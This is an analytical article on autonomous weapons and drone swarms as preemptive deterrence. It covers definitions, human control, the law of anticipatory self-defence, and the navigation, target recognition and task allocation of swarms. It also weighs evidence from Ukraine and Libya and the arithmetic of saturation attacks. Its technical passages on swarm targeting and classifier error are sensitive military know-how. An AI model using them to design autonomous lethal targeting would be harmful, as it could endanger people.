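# Autonomous drone swarms and automated weapons production as preemptive deterrence: the case for and against delegating force to AI

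## What does it mean to use autonomous weapons as a preemptive measure?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones, such as naval mines that explode when a hull comes near, are old. Small drones with cameras and onboard processors are now becoming attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers, and engineers are learning to link them into drone swarms that share information and divide tasks. Some governments, officers and technologists argue that a state should field such weapons on a large scale before any crisis begins, with factories able to replace them quickly, to deter rivals from attacking.

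This proposal is a form of preemptive deterrence. People use "autonomous" for very different machines, and "preemptive" more often describes a state that strikes first than one that deters an attack, so both terms need careful definition.

### Weapons defined by what they do

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", where engaging a target means applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses almost the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals in the surroundings,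 and it strikes when the readings match a stored description, which the ICRC calls a target profile. The user will probably not know in advance which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and its trigger can be as simple as a pressure plate and a spring.

By contrast, the crew of a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper watch video from the aircraft at a ground station, pick out a particular vehicle and release the missile themselves. The aircraft may hold its course on autopilot, but the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can navigate by itself. In a November 2026 explainer, the Turkish broadcaster Anews pointed out that not all military drones are autonomous weapons and that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

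A homing missile automates more of the attack, but a person still picks the target. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile aims at one tank, locks the missile's seeker onto the tank's image and fires. The missile then steers itself. The Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy looks much like a missile, but it is an autonomous weapon because no person picks the specific radar it attacks. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives on the radar.

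Mines are hard to classify. A soldier buries one, and a footstep sets it off days or years later. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense excludes them from its directive. The ICRC's position is stronger on function alone, since no person selects the victim. Mines differ from autonomous drones in reach and sensing. A mine lies still and reacts to whatever touches or passes it, while a drone can search many square kilometres and compare what its camera registers with a detailed profile.

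Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends largely on what it means for a person to have selected a target. If a commander orders drones to destroy a column of eight tanks that a scout has just reported at a bridge, the commander has selected a specific group, and the drones are semi-autonomous weapons under the American directive. If the order is instead to destroy any tank of a certain model inside a square twenty kilometres wide, the same drones are operating as autonomous weapons, because the directive does not treat a class of target, such as a model of tank, as a specific target group.

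Diplomats drew much the same line in September 2026, when the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed a non-binding text on autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The chair of the expert group that drafted the text explained its wording to delegates in a session for which the United Nations has published an automatic transcript, not an official record. He said that a formation the attackers have themselves identified counts as a specific group of targets, but a category within which the system determines what to hit does not. He added that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended, so on that reading a manufacturer cannot exempt a drone by describing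 it as a reconnaissance aircraft.

Despite the agreement, the definition of autonomous weapons is still disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of a shared definition as a critical gap in the American effort to put AI into weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the usual definition too broad to be very useful on its own, since it includes landmines, missile interceptors and, read literally, a chatbot that selects people online and posts propaganda aimed at them. They also find the UN text too broad. It covers only lethal weapons, but it describes them as capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which could include an interceptor that shoots down a missile over a city and kills people with the debris.

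Narrower definitions have a worse problem. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which set the standard so high that the ministry could truthfully deny having or wanting any. Other scholars require that the system be able to change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood object that armed forces could not lawfully use such a weapon because nobody could test it adequately beforehand, so the definition would settle the legal debate in advance. The broad definition is the practical one for discussing deterrence, because a rival facing ten thousand drones needs to know whether they can find his ships after he jams their radio links, and it matters little to him whether the software learns.

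### The person and the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe the human role by its position relative to the "loop" of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as the Reaper's crew do. A human on the loop can only watch the weapon and stop it. For example, warships carry radar-directed guns called close-in weapon systems, which in automatic mode fire at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after the weapon is activated. The simplest example is a mine. The last two kinds are both autonomous, because being able to stop an attack is different from choosing its target.

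According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use, except mines, have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, and armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. Several trends, including swarming and the growing use of AI in targeting, are weakening these practices.

"Human in the loop" is a popular phrase but an imprecise guide to US policy. Before the US directive on autonomous weapons was reissued in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in US defence policy. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for all three arrangements. The phrase has since appeared in the US military's targeting doctrine, which was revised without announcement in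 April 2026. Bloomberg journalists who saw the text described it in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which would put humans on the loop. A Pentagon official told the journalists that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible only if some decisions to use force are not critical, or if the official was speaking only about current practice.

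### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that attacking would leave them worse off than holding back. Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence, and strategists have used the distinction since. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening damaging retaliation whether or not the attack succeeds.

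A simple inequality shows where each one acts. A government that weighs costs and gains will attack if

*pG − C − qR > S*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* the value of what it would win, *C* the cost of the fighting, *q* the chance that the victim retaliates, *R* the damage from that retaliation, and *S* the value of holding back. Drones that can sink landing ships in mid-crossing lower *p* and raise *C*, which is denial. Drones that can burn the attacker's refineries a thousand kilometres behind the front raise *R*, which is punishment. Threats of punishment have a familiar weakness in *q*: the attacker may doubt that the victim will retaliate once the territory is lost and retaliation would only bring more destruction. Denial asks for less faith, since a state under attack can be expected to defend itself. Either way the opponent has to know about the force beforehand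 and believe that it works, so a secret swarm deters nobody.

*S*, the term on the right of the inequality, is what the government expects if it does not attack, and it depends partly on what its rival has built. A swarm that would defeat an invasion fleet might also be able to destroy the other side's airfields at the start of a war. If so, it lowers *p* for a government that wants conquest, but it also lowers *S* for a government that only fears attack.

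### Building early and striking early

"Preemptive" can refer to three policies. In preemptive deterrence, a state fields a force before any crisis to deter an attack, and the force may never fight. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes first because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. In the terms above, *S* has fallen sharply, since waiting now means being hit first. In a preventive attack, a state strikes to stop a rival from becoming stronger. No enemy attack is imminent, but the attacker expects both *p* and *S* to fall with every year it waits.

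Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the usual example of a preemptive attack, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israel acted to stop Iraq from getting one. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

International law treats the three policies very differently. Arming early is lawful in principle. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice found no rule limiting the level of a state's armaments, except limits the state has accepted. Striking is generally unlawful, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against other states. The main exception, in Article 51, preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

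Lawyers disagree about whether those last words rule out self-defence before an attack. The case for allowing it goes back to December 1837, when rebels against British rule in Canada were using the steamboat *Caroline* to bring men and supplies from the American side of the Niagara River. A British force crossed the river at night, seized the boat at its mooring in New York State, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, told Britain that it would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also required that the force used be neither unreasonable nor excessive. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

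Supporters of anticipatory self-defence argue that the "inherent" right in Article 51 is the right that predates the UN Charter, which lets a state strike first against an imminent attack. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General took that position in 2004, provided that no other means would deflect the attack and the response was proportionate. Strict readers answer that the words "if an armed attack occurs" rule out striking first. The International Court of Justice expressly left the question open in 1986 because neither side had raised it.

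States and lawyers also disagree about what counts as imminent. Webster's wording suggests an attack minutes or hours away. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the US government argued for adapting the concept to the capabilities and objectives of modern adversaries, who might strike without visible preparation. Some lawyers now ask whether the state would have any later chance to stop the attack. Critics reply that such a flexible test would allow states to justify preventive attacks by calling them preemptive. The 2004 panel said that a state must take its case to the Security Council if the threat it fears is not imminent.

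Bombing a rival's half-built drone factory would be preventive, and unlawful on the prevailing view unless the Security Council had authorised it. Hitting launch trucks whose crews have orders to fire within the hour would be preemptive, and lawful for those who accept Webster's test, if nothing else would stop the launch. A standing swarm makes a less clear case, between these two, more likely. Drones stored in containers with target profiles already loaded may need no visible mobilisation before use, so an anxious neighbour has little evidence of whether the rival intends to attack or is only ready to.

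### Four decisions that machines could take over

Talk of handing "the decision" to machines conflates at least four decisions: what to produce, which target to hit, when to fire, and whether to begin hostilities. The ICRC makes a useful objection to the word "decision", because a human always decides to launch the weapon. Delegation here means that people settle a question in advance and in general terms, and a machine fills in the particulars.

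Of the decisions delegated to AI, those about production are the least like a use of force. Software could track losses at the front, predict which drone model the enemy has learned to jam, and switch a factory to a different model without waiting for a ministry's approval. That choice doesn't directly lead to a strike, but it determines how large a force exists and how soon.

A weapon is autonomous when it selects its own targets. Selection involves two judgements: that a category of object is a lawful target, and that the object the sensor has detected belongs to that category. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, notes that a commander may be right that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without establishing that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". A person who approves only the category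 leaves the identification of each object to the machine.

An operator can choose a target and let software decide when to fire. Under the American directive, a weapon used this way is still semi-autonomous. The delay can still matter a good deal, because a truck that was alone on a road when the operator selected it may be parked beside a school when the missile arrives.

A government could delegate the decision to start a war without meaning to. For example, a swarm might patrol a disputed strait in peacetime with standing permission to fire on any warship that crosses a line. If a vessel strays over it, or the software mistakes a coastguard cutter for a frigate, the swarm may fire the first shots of a war without any further order. The ICRC holds that each such attack begins when a person activates the system, and that the commander must assess in advance every strike it could make, across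 the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This is feasible for a gun that guards a ship through one engagement, but far harder for a deterrent force left switched on for months. Keeping the drones dormant until a person orders them out removes this difficulty, but makes the response somewhat slower.

The argument for delegation starts from the limits of human control. Missiles and drones can arrive faster than people can assess them, jamming cuts the links that remote pilots depend on, and no army has enough pilots to fly tens of thousands of drones one by one. The American targeting doctrine of 2026 includes the warning that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Advocates reason that a force without those limits would be hard to weaken, and that a rival who sees this will not attack. Critics make three main objections.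 They argue that such forces could reward whoever fires first, and so tempt both sides to attack in a crisis. They also fear that opposing machines could turn a skirmish into a war before anyone steps in. This concern underlies the suggestion in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armed forces may need to design and use these systems at human speed. Finally, they ask who would answer for a wrongful death, since the law of armed conflict places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN talks, summarised their case in a report by ThePrint.

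## How does a drone swarm find and attack targets, and how reliable is it?

Supporters of a standing swarm assume it could still find and hit its targets after an enemy jammed its radio links. Each drone would have to work out where it is, recognise a target, pass the detection to the other drones, agree on which one attacks, and steer itself to impact. Engineers have made each of these steps work, some of them in daily combat, but there is no good public evidence yet of a large swarm performing all of them in battle.

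### From launch to impact

A drone normally gets its position from satellites, but a jammer can drown out their signal. The drone can still estimate its own movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes, though small errors add up. Software can correct the estimate with a camera by following recognisable points on the ground from one frame to the next and calculating how far the aircraft has moved, a technique called visual odometry. It can also match the view against stored satellite pictures, which removes the accumulated error. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes Ukrainian long-range drones that use such methods to cross a belt of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide, often on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. Visual odometry is harder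 at greater heights because the camera sees fewer distinct features on the ground. The American manufacturer Skydio could at first use it only below 30 metres, and later extended it to 300 metres.

Near the target, the drone runs its camera images through a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The network marks each object that resembles a vehicle, a gun or a person with a category and a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold, the software treats the object as a possible target. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets but also flags more harmless objects. Ukrainian firms train small networks for narrow tasks because large ones would not run on the cheap chips in attritable drones. According to CSIS, recognition in combat now works at about 1 kilometre on average, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

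In a swarm, the drone then sends the others a short message with the object's category, estimated position and confidence score, which takes far less radio capacity than video. The receiving drones' software must work out whether two messages refer to the same object. If two drones each misjudge their own position by 50 metres, they may report one tank as two. In May 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Izvestia.kiev.ua, citing The Telegraph, described a British test in Wales in which two of eight quadcopters flew ahead to search while the others tracked objects standing in for an armoured column. A person authorised the simulated bombing.

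A swarm can use an auction to divide targets among its drones. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulate a simple one in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, in which defending drones chase attackers that have scattered. The software ranks the attackers by how far they have travelled from the point where they scattered. Starting with the highest-ranked, it assigns each attacker the nearest defender still free. Each spare defender then chases the attacker closest to it. The software repeats the allocation at every time step, so a drone may change targets in mid-flight.

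Suppose attacker A ranks above attacker B. Drone 1 is 300 metres from A and 200 metres from B, and drone 2 is 500 metres from A and 600 metres from B. A gets drone 1 and B gets drone 2, so the drones fly 900 metres in total. The opposite assignment would take only 700 metres. The method is quick and deals with the most urgent target first, but it can waste flying time.

This method also depends heavily on communication. Clark and colleagues point out that the defenders need either perfect links or perfect knowledge of the scene so that each can calculate the same allocation. If drone 1 misses the message about target A, it will go for target B as the nearest defender, while drone 2 still calculates that B is its own target, so both chase B. Other auctions have less strict requirements. Each drone calculates a bid for a target, such as its flying time, sends it to its neighbours, and withdraws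 if it receives a better one. The bids spread until the drones agree. But if a jammer cuts communication between two halves of the swarm, both halves can still end up attacking the same target.

In the last step, terminal guidance, an operator or the recognition software marks the target in the image, a tracking program finds the same pattern in each new frame, and the flight controller steers towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for $50 to $100 that does this on small drones. When a target such as a truck appears in the pilot's magnified view, the pilot flips a switch, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. It will probably hit the target, but not at a chosen spot, so a hit on a tank may break its tracks without killing the crew.

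A person picks the truck and the drone flies the last stretch alone, so the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive, like the Javelin missile. Much of the confusion about "AI drones" comes from grouping these weapons with drones that choose their own targets.

### Why jamming moves decisions onto the drone

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies using live video. Portable jammers protect vehicles and trenches within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone that enters this zone loses contact with its pilot shortly before impact, and either falls or keeps flying straight. If the pilot locks the drone onto the target from 500 metres away, the jammer matters much less, because the drone needs no signal to cross the last 300 metres, which takes 12 seconds at 25 metres a second.

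Terminal guidance also helps when there is no jamming. Hills and the curve of the earth block the radio link as a drone descends. The link can also lag by two or three seconds, according to people CSIS interviewed, and a truck going 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

All this still requires a pilot to see the target first. If jamming covers the whole approach, the pilot never sees it, and the drone has to find and select a target by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said in *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (Reuters, 2024) that his organisation was already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone.

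Staffing is also a reason to automate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) puts the crew for one FPV strike at three to six people. Serhiy Kupriienko, whose company Swarmer writes software that links drones, told Reuters that human pilots struggle to run operations with more than five drones.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy if pilots control them through a fibre-optic cable. Russia introduced such drones in 2024, according to a Euromaidan Press timeline. The cable unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot can keep control until impact. But the cable adds weight and limits range, and each drone still needs a pilot, so this method is better suited to accurate single strikes than to launching thousands of drones at once.

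### What the drones do by themselves in Ukraine

Terminal guidance is the best-documented autonomous function in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built or ordered that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, but this does not show how many arrived. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently.

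The Ukrainian defence ministry reported a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The scale is unclear without a starting number, and the label "AI-guided" can include drones whose pilots chose the target. The ministry has also been running trials of target detection, in which each FPV drone had to fly two kilometres and then detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away.

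The strongest sign that Ukraine has gone further is the Hornet, a drone it uses against Russian supply vehicles. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports analysts' claims that Hornets identify and track targets by themselves after being launched towards a designated area. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, said that Ukraine could send hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they found them. If nobody approves the individual strikes, Hornets are fully autonomous weapons. However, the claim comes from outside analysts, and Ukrainian officials have generally said that a person decides whether to attack.

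Evidence about Russia is weaker still. In December 2026, UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* relayed remarks by Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, and that their target recognition made a significant number of errors. A Ukrainian air force colonel quoted in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* said that jet-powered Gerans could recognise and follow targets, but that the extent of Russia's use of AI was hard to judge. *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent. It says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", yet it calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous and warns that Russia is already fielding such systems.

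Air defence is easier for the software because an attack drone against the sky is simpler to recognise than a truck among trees. Even so, Varenikova reports in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* that the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall claimed only dozens of AI-assisted interceptions over several months, among thousands of interceptions in total. SkyFall was also quietly testing software that recognises people.

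Swarming is the least proven part of the technology. In early 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine, and no swarms in the field that communicated, made decisions and adapted together. Later that year *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter summary of press reports, described small groups of Ukrainian drones that coordinated their attacks under one pilot. It also relayed a claim by Ukrainian security agents that AI took over some drones that lost contact with their pilots during the long-range raids of June 2025. Neither claim comes with data that outsiders could check. The British government laboratory Dstl reported in September 2026 that the army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft, which is hundreds of times smaller than a deterrent force of thousands.

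### Where the 80% hit rate came from

Articles about military AI often say that machine guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The earliest traceable version of the upper figure is a forecast Makarchuk gave Reuters in July 2024. He said that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, and he predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. The Reuters article mentioned no trial to support the prediction.

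Within three months, the prediction was being reported as a result. In October, DefenseMirror's *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) reported that the hit rate of Ukrainian drones had already risen from 50% to 80%, and credited a scouting drone that identifies targets. In November, the Christian Science Monitor still reported the 80% as a prediction. The full claim, with the lower starting point of 10–20%, appeared in the CSIS study in March 2025. Its evidence is that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. Some of those companies sell the guidance systems. There is no published count of launches and hits.

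The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting rate. A rate of 80% is roughly double the 30–50% that Makarchuk gave for most units and at least four times a rate of 10–20%, but the CSIS study itself gives a rate of 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Machine guidance probably helps beginners most. A Ukrainian drone commander who goes by "Michael" made a similar point when he disputed the 80% claim in Euromaidan Press (2025), which was summarising a report in Forbes. He said that a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could also reach 80%, and that his own unit's tests of the AI system were "quite inconclusive".

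Other combat figures are lower or come from sellers. A pilot in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade told RBC-Ukraine that about half of its first 20 strikes with The Fourth Law's module succeeded. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The company's founder claimed in UNITED24 Media that the module made strikes two to four times more effective. Overall, the evidence supports a real improvement, perhaps a doubling for ordinary crews, with wide uncertainty.

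The 80% success rate is the share of drones that struck within what operators call a "reasonable radius" of a target a person had already confirmed. It therefore measures steering and is no evidence that a drone can pick the right target.

A hit rate for guidance also doesn't show how many drones get through defenses. Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones that Russia launched in the week to 4 November 2026, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*. If that is roughly right, only about 9% of the drones would have reached their targets even with perfect guidance.

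### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Writers sometimes cite an attack in Libya as the first time an autonomous weapon hunted people. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that a year earlier, as forces of the Tripoli government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

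The report described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not establish that any were operating autonomously during the attack or identify anyone killed by one. STM's chief executive denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. However, he had an interest in saying so, and the company had advertised the drone's machine-learning software. Wreckage looks the same whichever mode the drone was in. Flight logs or testimony from the operators could settle the question, but neither is public. The case is good evidence that such drones had reached a battlefield by 2020, but it does little to establish that one chose a human target there.

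### How performance changes as swarms grow

Since nobody has fought with a large swarm, most knowledge of how they scale comes from simulation. Clark and colleagues, who work mainly at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated a battle in which attacking drones fly at a valuable target and defending drones come out to meet them. The outcome depended on an "effective" number of attackers:

*N*ₑ ≈ *A* × *N*ₐ × (*λ*ₐ/*λ*_d)^0.6

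Here *N*ₐ is the actual number of attackers, *λ*ₐ and *λ*_d are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire, and *A* is a factor that shrinks as the defenders' weapon range grows relative to the attackers'. The defence won once it had about twice as many drones as *N*ₑ. This threshold is approximate, because on the smooth curve Clark and colleagues fitted to their results, about a fifth of the attackers still survive at that point.

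In the formula, doubling the defenders' rate of fire cuts the effective size of the attack by about a third, while doubling the number of defenders has the same effect as halving the size of the attack. Clark and colleagues compare two drones for defending against 50 attackers. One fires twice as fast, and the other has a 50% longer range. With their fitted values, the defence needs about 99 of the fast-firing drones or about 83 of the long-range ones, so the long-range drone is the better buy unless it costs over 20% more. Extra drones cannot always make up for short range, though. When the defenders' range fell below a critical level, the effective size of the attacking swarm became 10 to 100 times larger.

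A second simulation tested communication by having 4 to 20 underwater vehicles search an area while some were randomly lost. When the vehicles could share data, the survivors took over the lost vehicles' sections. Without sharing, the group needed about three times the effective size to cover 20% of the area, and about ten times to cover 80%. A swarm whose links are jammed therefore loses much of the benefit of being a swarm, and making up for that with extra drones is expensive.

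Better planning can also reduce the number of drones needed. In one example of pursuing scattered attackers, the auction method sent out all ten defenders, while a program that optimised their flight paths needed only five. However, that program may be too slow to run during a battle.

There is much less evidence from the field. In an exercise between American military academies, teams flew up to 25 drones each. Swarms that assigned each target to a different drone did better than those in which every drone went for its nearest enemy, and the number of drones also mattered a good deal. Repeating such exercises with many different swarm sizes would cost too much, so the researchers turned to simulation. They don't claim to have found universal laws, and their models leave out lost messages, delays and limited radio capacity. An enemy would try hardest to cause these problems, and they are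 likely to get worse as more drones share the same frequencies.

### False alarms, decoys and shared errors

Even an accurate classifier can pick many wrong targets if real ones are rare. Suppose an area has 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military, and a classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles but wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It would flag 47 or 48 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones, so about 29% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian.

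The share of flagged vehicles that are civilian depends on the surroundings as much as on the software. If the same classifier searches a column in which half the vehicles are military, only about 2% of those it flags are civilian. If it searches a city with 5 military vehicles in every 1,000, about 81% are. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same error rates in each place. An army therefore needs to know where a drone will search before it can judge whether the drone is accurate enough, and an army that builds its force years before a war cannot know this exactly.

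Error rates change outside the test range. "Michael" found that the system would lock on only if a target stood out clearly from its background, and that this was harder in summer. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken cameras, and soldiers in woodland are difficult to track. Navigation errors add to the danger, because a drone that has drifted into the wrong area may search among civilians or friendly troops. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* cited that risk on a 200-kilometre flight as a reason to limit autonomy.

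An enemy will also try to cause errors with decoys. Both armies in Ukraine set out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. The CSIS study says AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition. Both can be true at different times, because the enemy builds new decoys after a network learns to reject the old ones. Ukrainian engineers therefore continually retrain their models on fresh combat footage. A peacetime force has no such footage, so its software could be out of date on the first day of a war.

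Identical drones make each of these problems worse because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three drones examine every vehicle in the first example, and the swarm attacks only if at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, the number of civilian vehicles flagged falls from 19 to about 1. If all three run the same network and see each vehicle from similar angles, they may all wrongly flag the same 19, and the vote would not reduce the number. Real drones would fall between these two cases.

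The same applies to failures across a whole force. Suppose a new camouflage net has a one-in-ten chance of defeating any given recognition program. In a force of 10,000 drones with independently built programs, about 1,000 would fail. If all 10,000 run the same program, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that they all do. The average loss is the same, but a state that relies on the swarm to stop an invasion could lose its whole defence at once.

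Buying from several manufacturers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled others, including networks trained on different pictures. Military suppliers may also be training on the same data. According to Varenikova, dozens of companies train their software on the same Ukrainian videos of drone interceptions. Britain plans to give up to 12 firms access to a single Ukrainian database of more than 6 million detections, the UK Ministry of Defence announced in *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Combat data on that scale should improve each firm's product, but a gap in the database, such as a vehicle or a season it barely covers, could cause the same weakness in all of them. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, would make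 shared errors less likely but would also make the drone heavier and more expensive.

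## Why might large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons deter an attack?

Supporters of mass drone forces accept that many drones will miss, crash, or be jammed or shot down. They argue that a state can still afford enough of them to defeat an attack, and that a rival who expects to fail will not attack. This reasoning is called deterrence by denial. Much of the detailed work on it concerns Taiwan, because a Chinese invasion force would have to cross about 170 kilometres of open water in ships that China could not quickly replace.

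### The argument for mass

Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, made the best-known version of this argument on 28 August 2023, when she announced the Replicator Initiative, a plan to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems. She said that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States would counter it with "mass of our own", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. Breaking Defense quoted her contrasting "large, exquisite, expensive, and few" weapons with "small, smart, cheap, and many" ones. She wanted both, but thought the United States had been too slow to buy the cheap ones. Large numbers would also protect the force. In a later speech reported by the U.S. Department of Defense, she imagined so many small satellites in orbit that an enemy could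 not destroy or degrade them all.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, applied this idea to Taiwan in June 2024, when he declared his intention "to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) takes this remark as its starting point. In Paparo's plan, the drones would make the invaders "utterly miserable" and buy time for other forces to arrive, so the plan would deter China only if China also expected those forces to come.

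Hicks and Paparo both assume that crewed forces are too few and too slow to replace. The Pentagon often takes more than ten years after signing a contract to get equipment to troops (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). Taiwan will not receive three short-range air-defence systems from a November 2025 contract until February 2031. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* cites wargames in which the United States loses dozens of ships and runs out of long-range munitions within a week. Drones look attractive because the $8.1 billion cost of the 66 F-16 fighters that Taiwan moved to buy in 2019 would pay for 81,000 drones at $100,000 each.

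Defence companies make the same argument and stand to profit from it. Chris Brose, an executive at the American drone and software maker Anduril, argued in his 2020 book *The Kill Chain* that the United States should rely less on small numbers of expensive crewed platforms and more on large networks of cheap autonomous ones. A sale to Taiwan that the US government cleared in 2024 included 291 of Anduril's Altius attack drones, according to FlightGlobal. In a 2025 article about Replicator, Brose told Robertson he hoped people would one day trace the change back to the Biden administration but credit Biden's successors with "the real scale". He may be right that a useful force has to be much larger than Replicator.

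### How saturation works

A warship can track and shoot at only so many targets at once, and it carries a limited number of interceptor missiles. Suppose a fleet can stop 80 drones in one salvo, and every drone that gets past the defences hits a ship. If 100 drones arrive together, the fleet takes 20 hits. If 200 arrive, it takes 120, so doubling the number of drones produces six times as many hits. In general, a fleet that can stop *K* drones takes *N* − *K* hits from a salvo of *N*, and none if *N* is smaller than *K*.

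This result holds only if the defence can stop no more than a limited number of weapons. A defence might instead stop a constant share of incoming weapons, in which case doubling the salvo only doubles the hits.

| Drones arriving together | Hits if the fleet can stop 80 | Hits if the fleet stops 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 |
| 400 | 320 | 80 |

A test with 100 drones could not distinguish the two kinds of defence. Real defences probably behave like the right-hand column in small attacks and like the middle column once crews and launchers are overwhelmed. Ukraine's claim to have stopped about 91% of nearly 8,000 Russian drones in a week is weak evidence of how defences perform when overwhelmed, because those attacks were spread over several days and a long front, and the defenders could reload.

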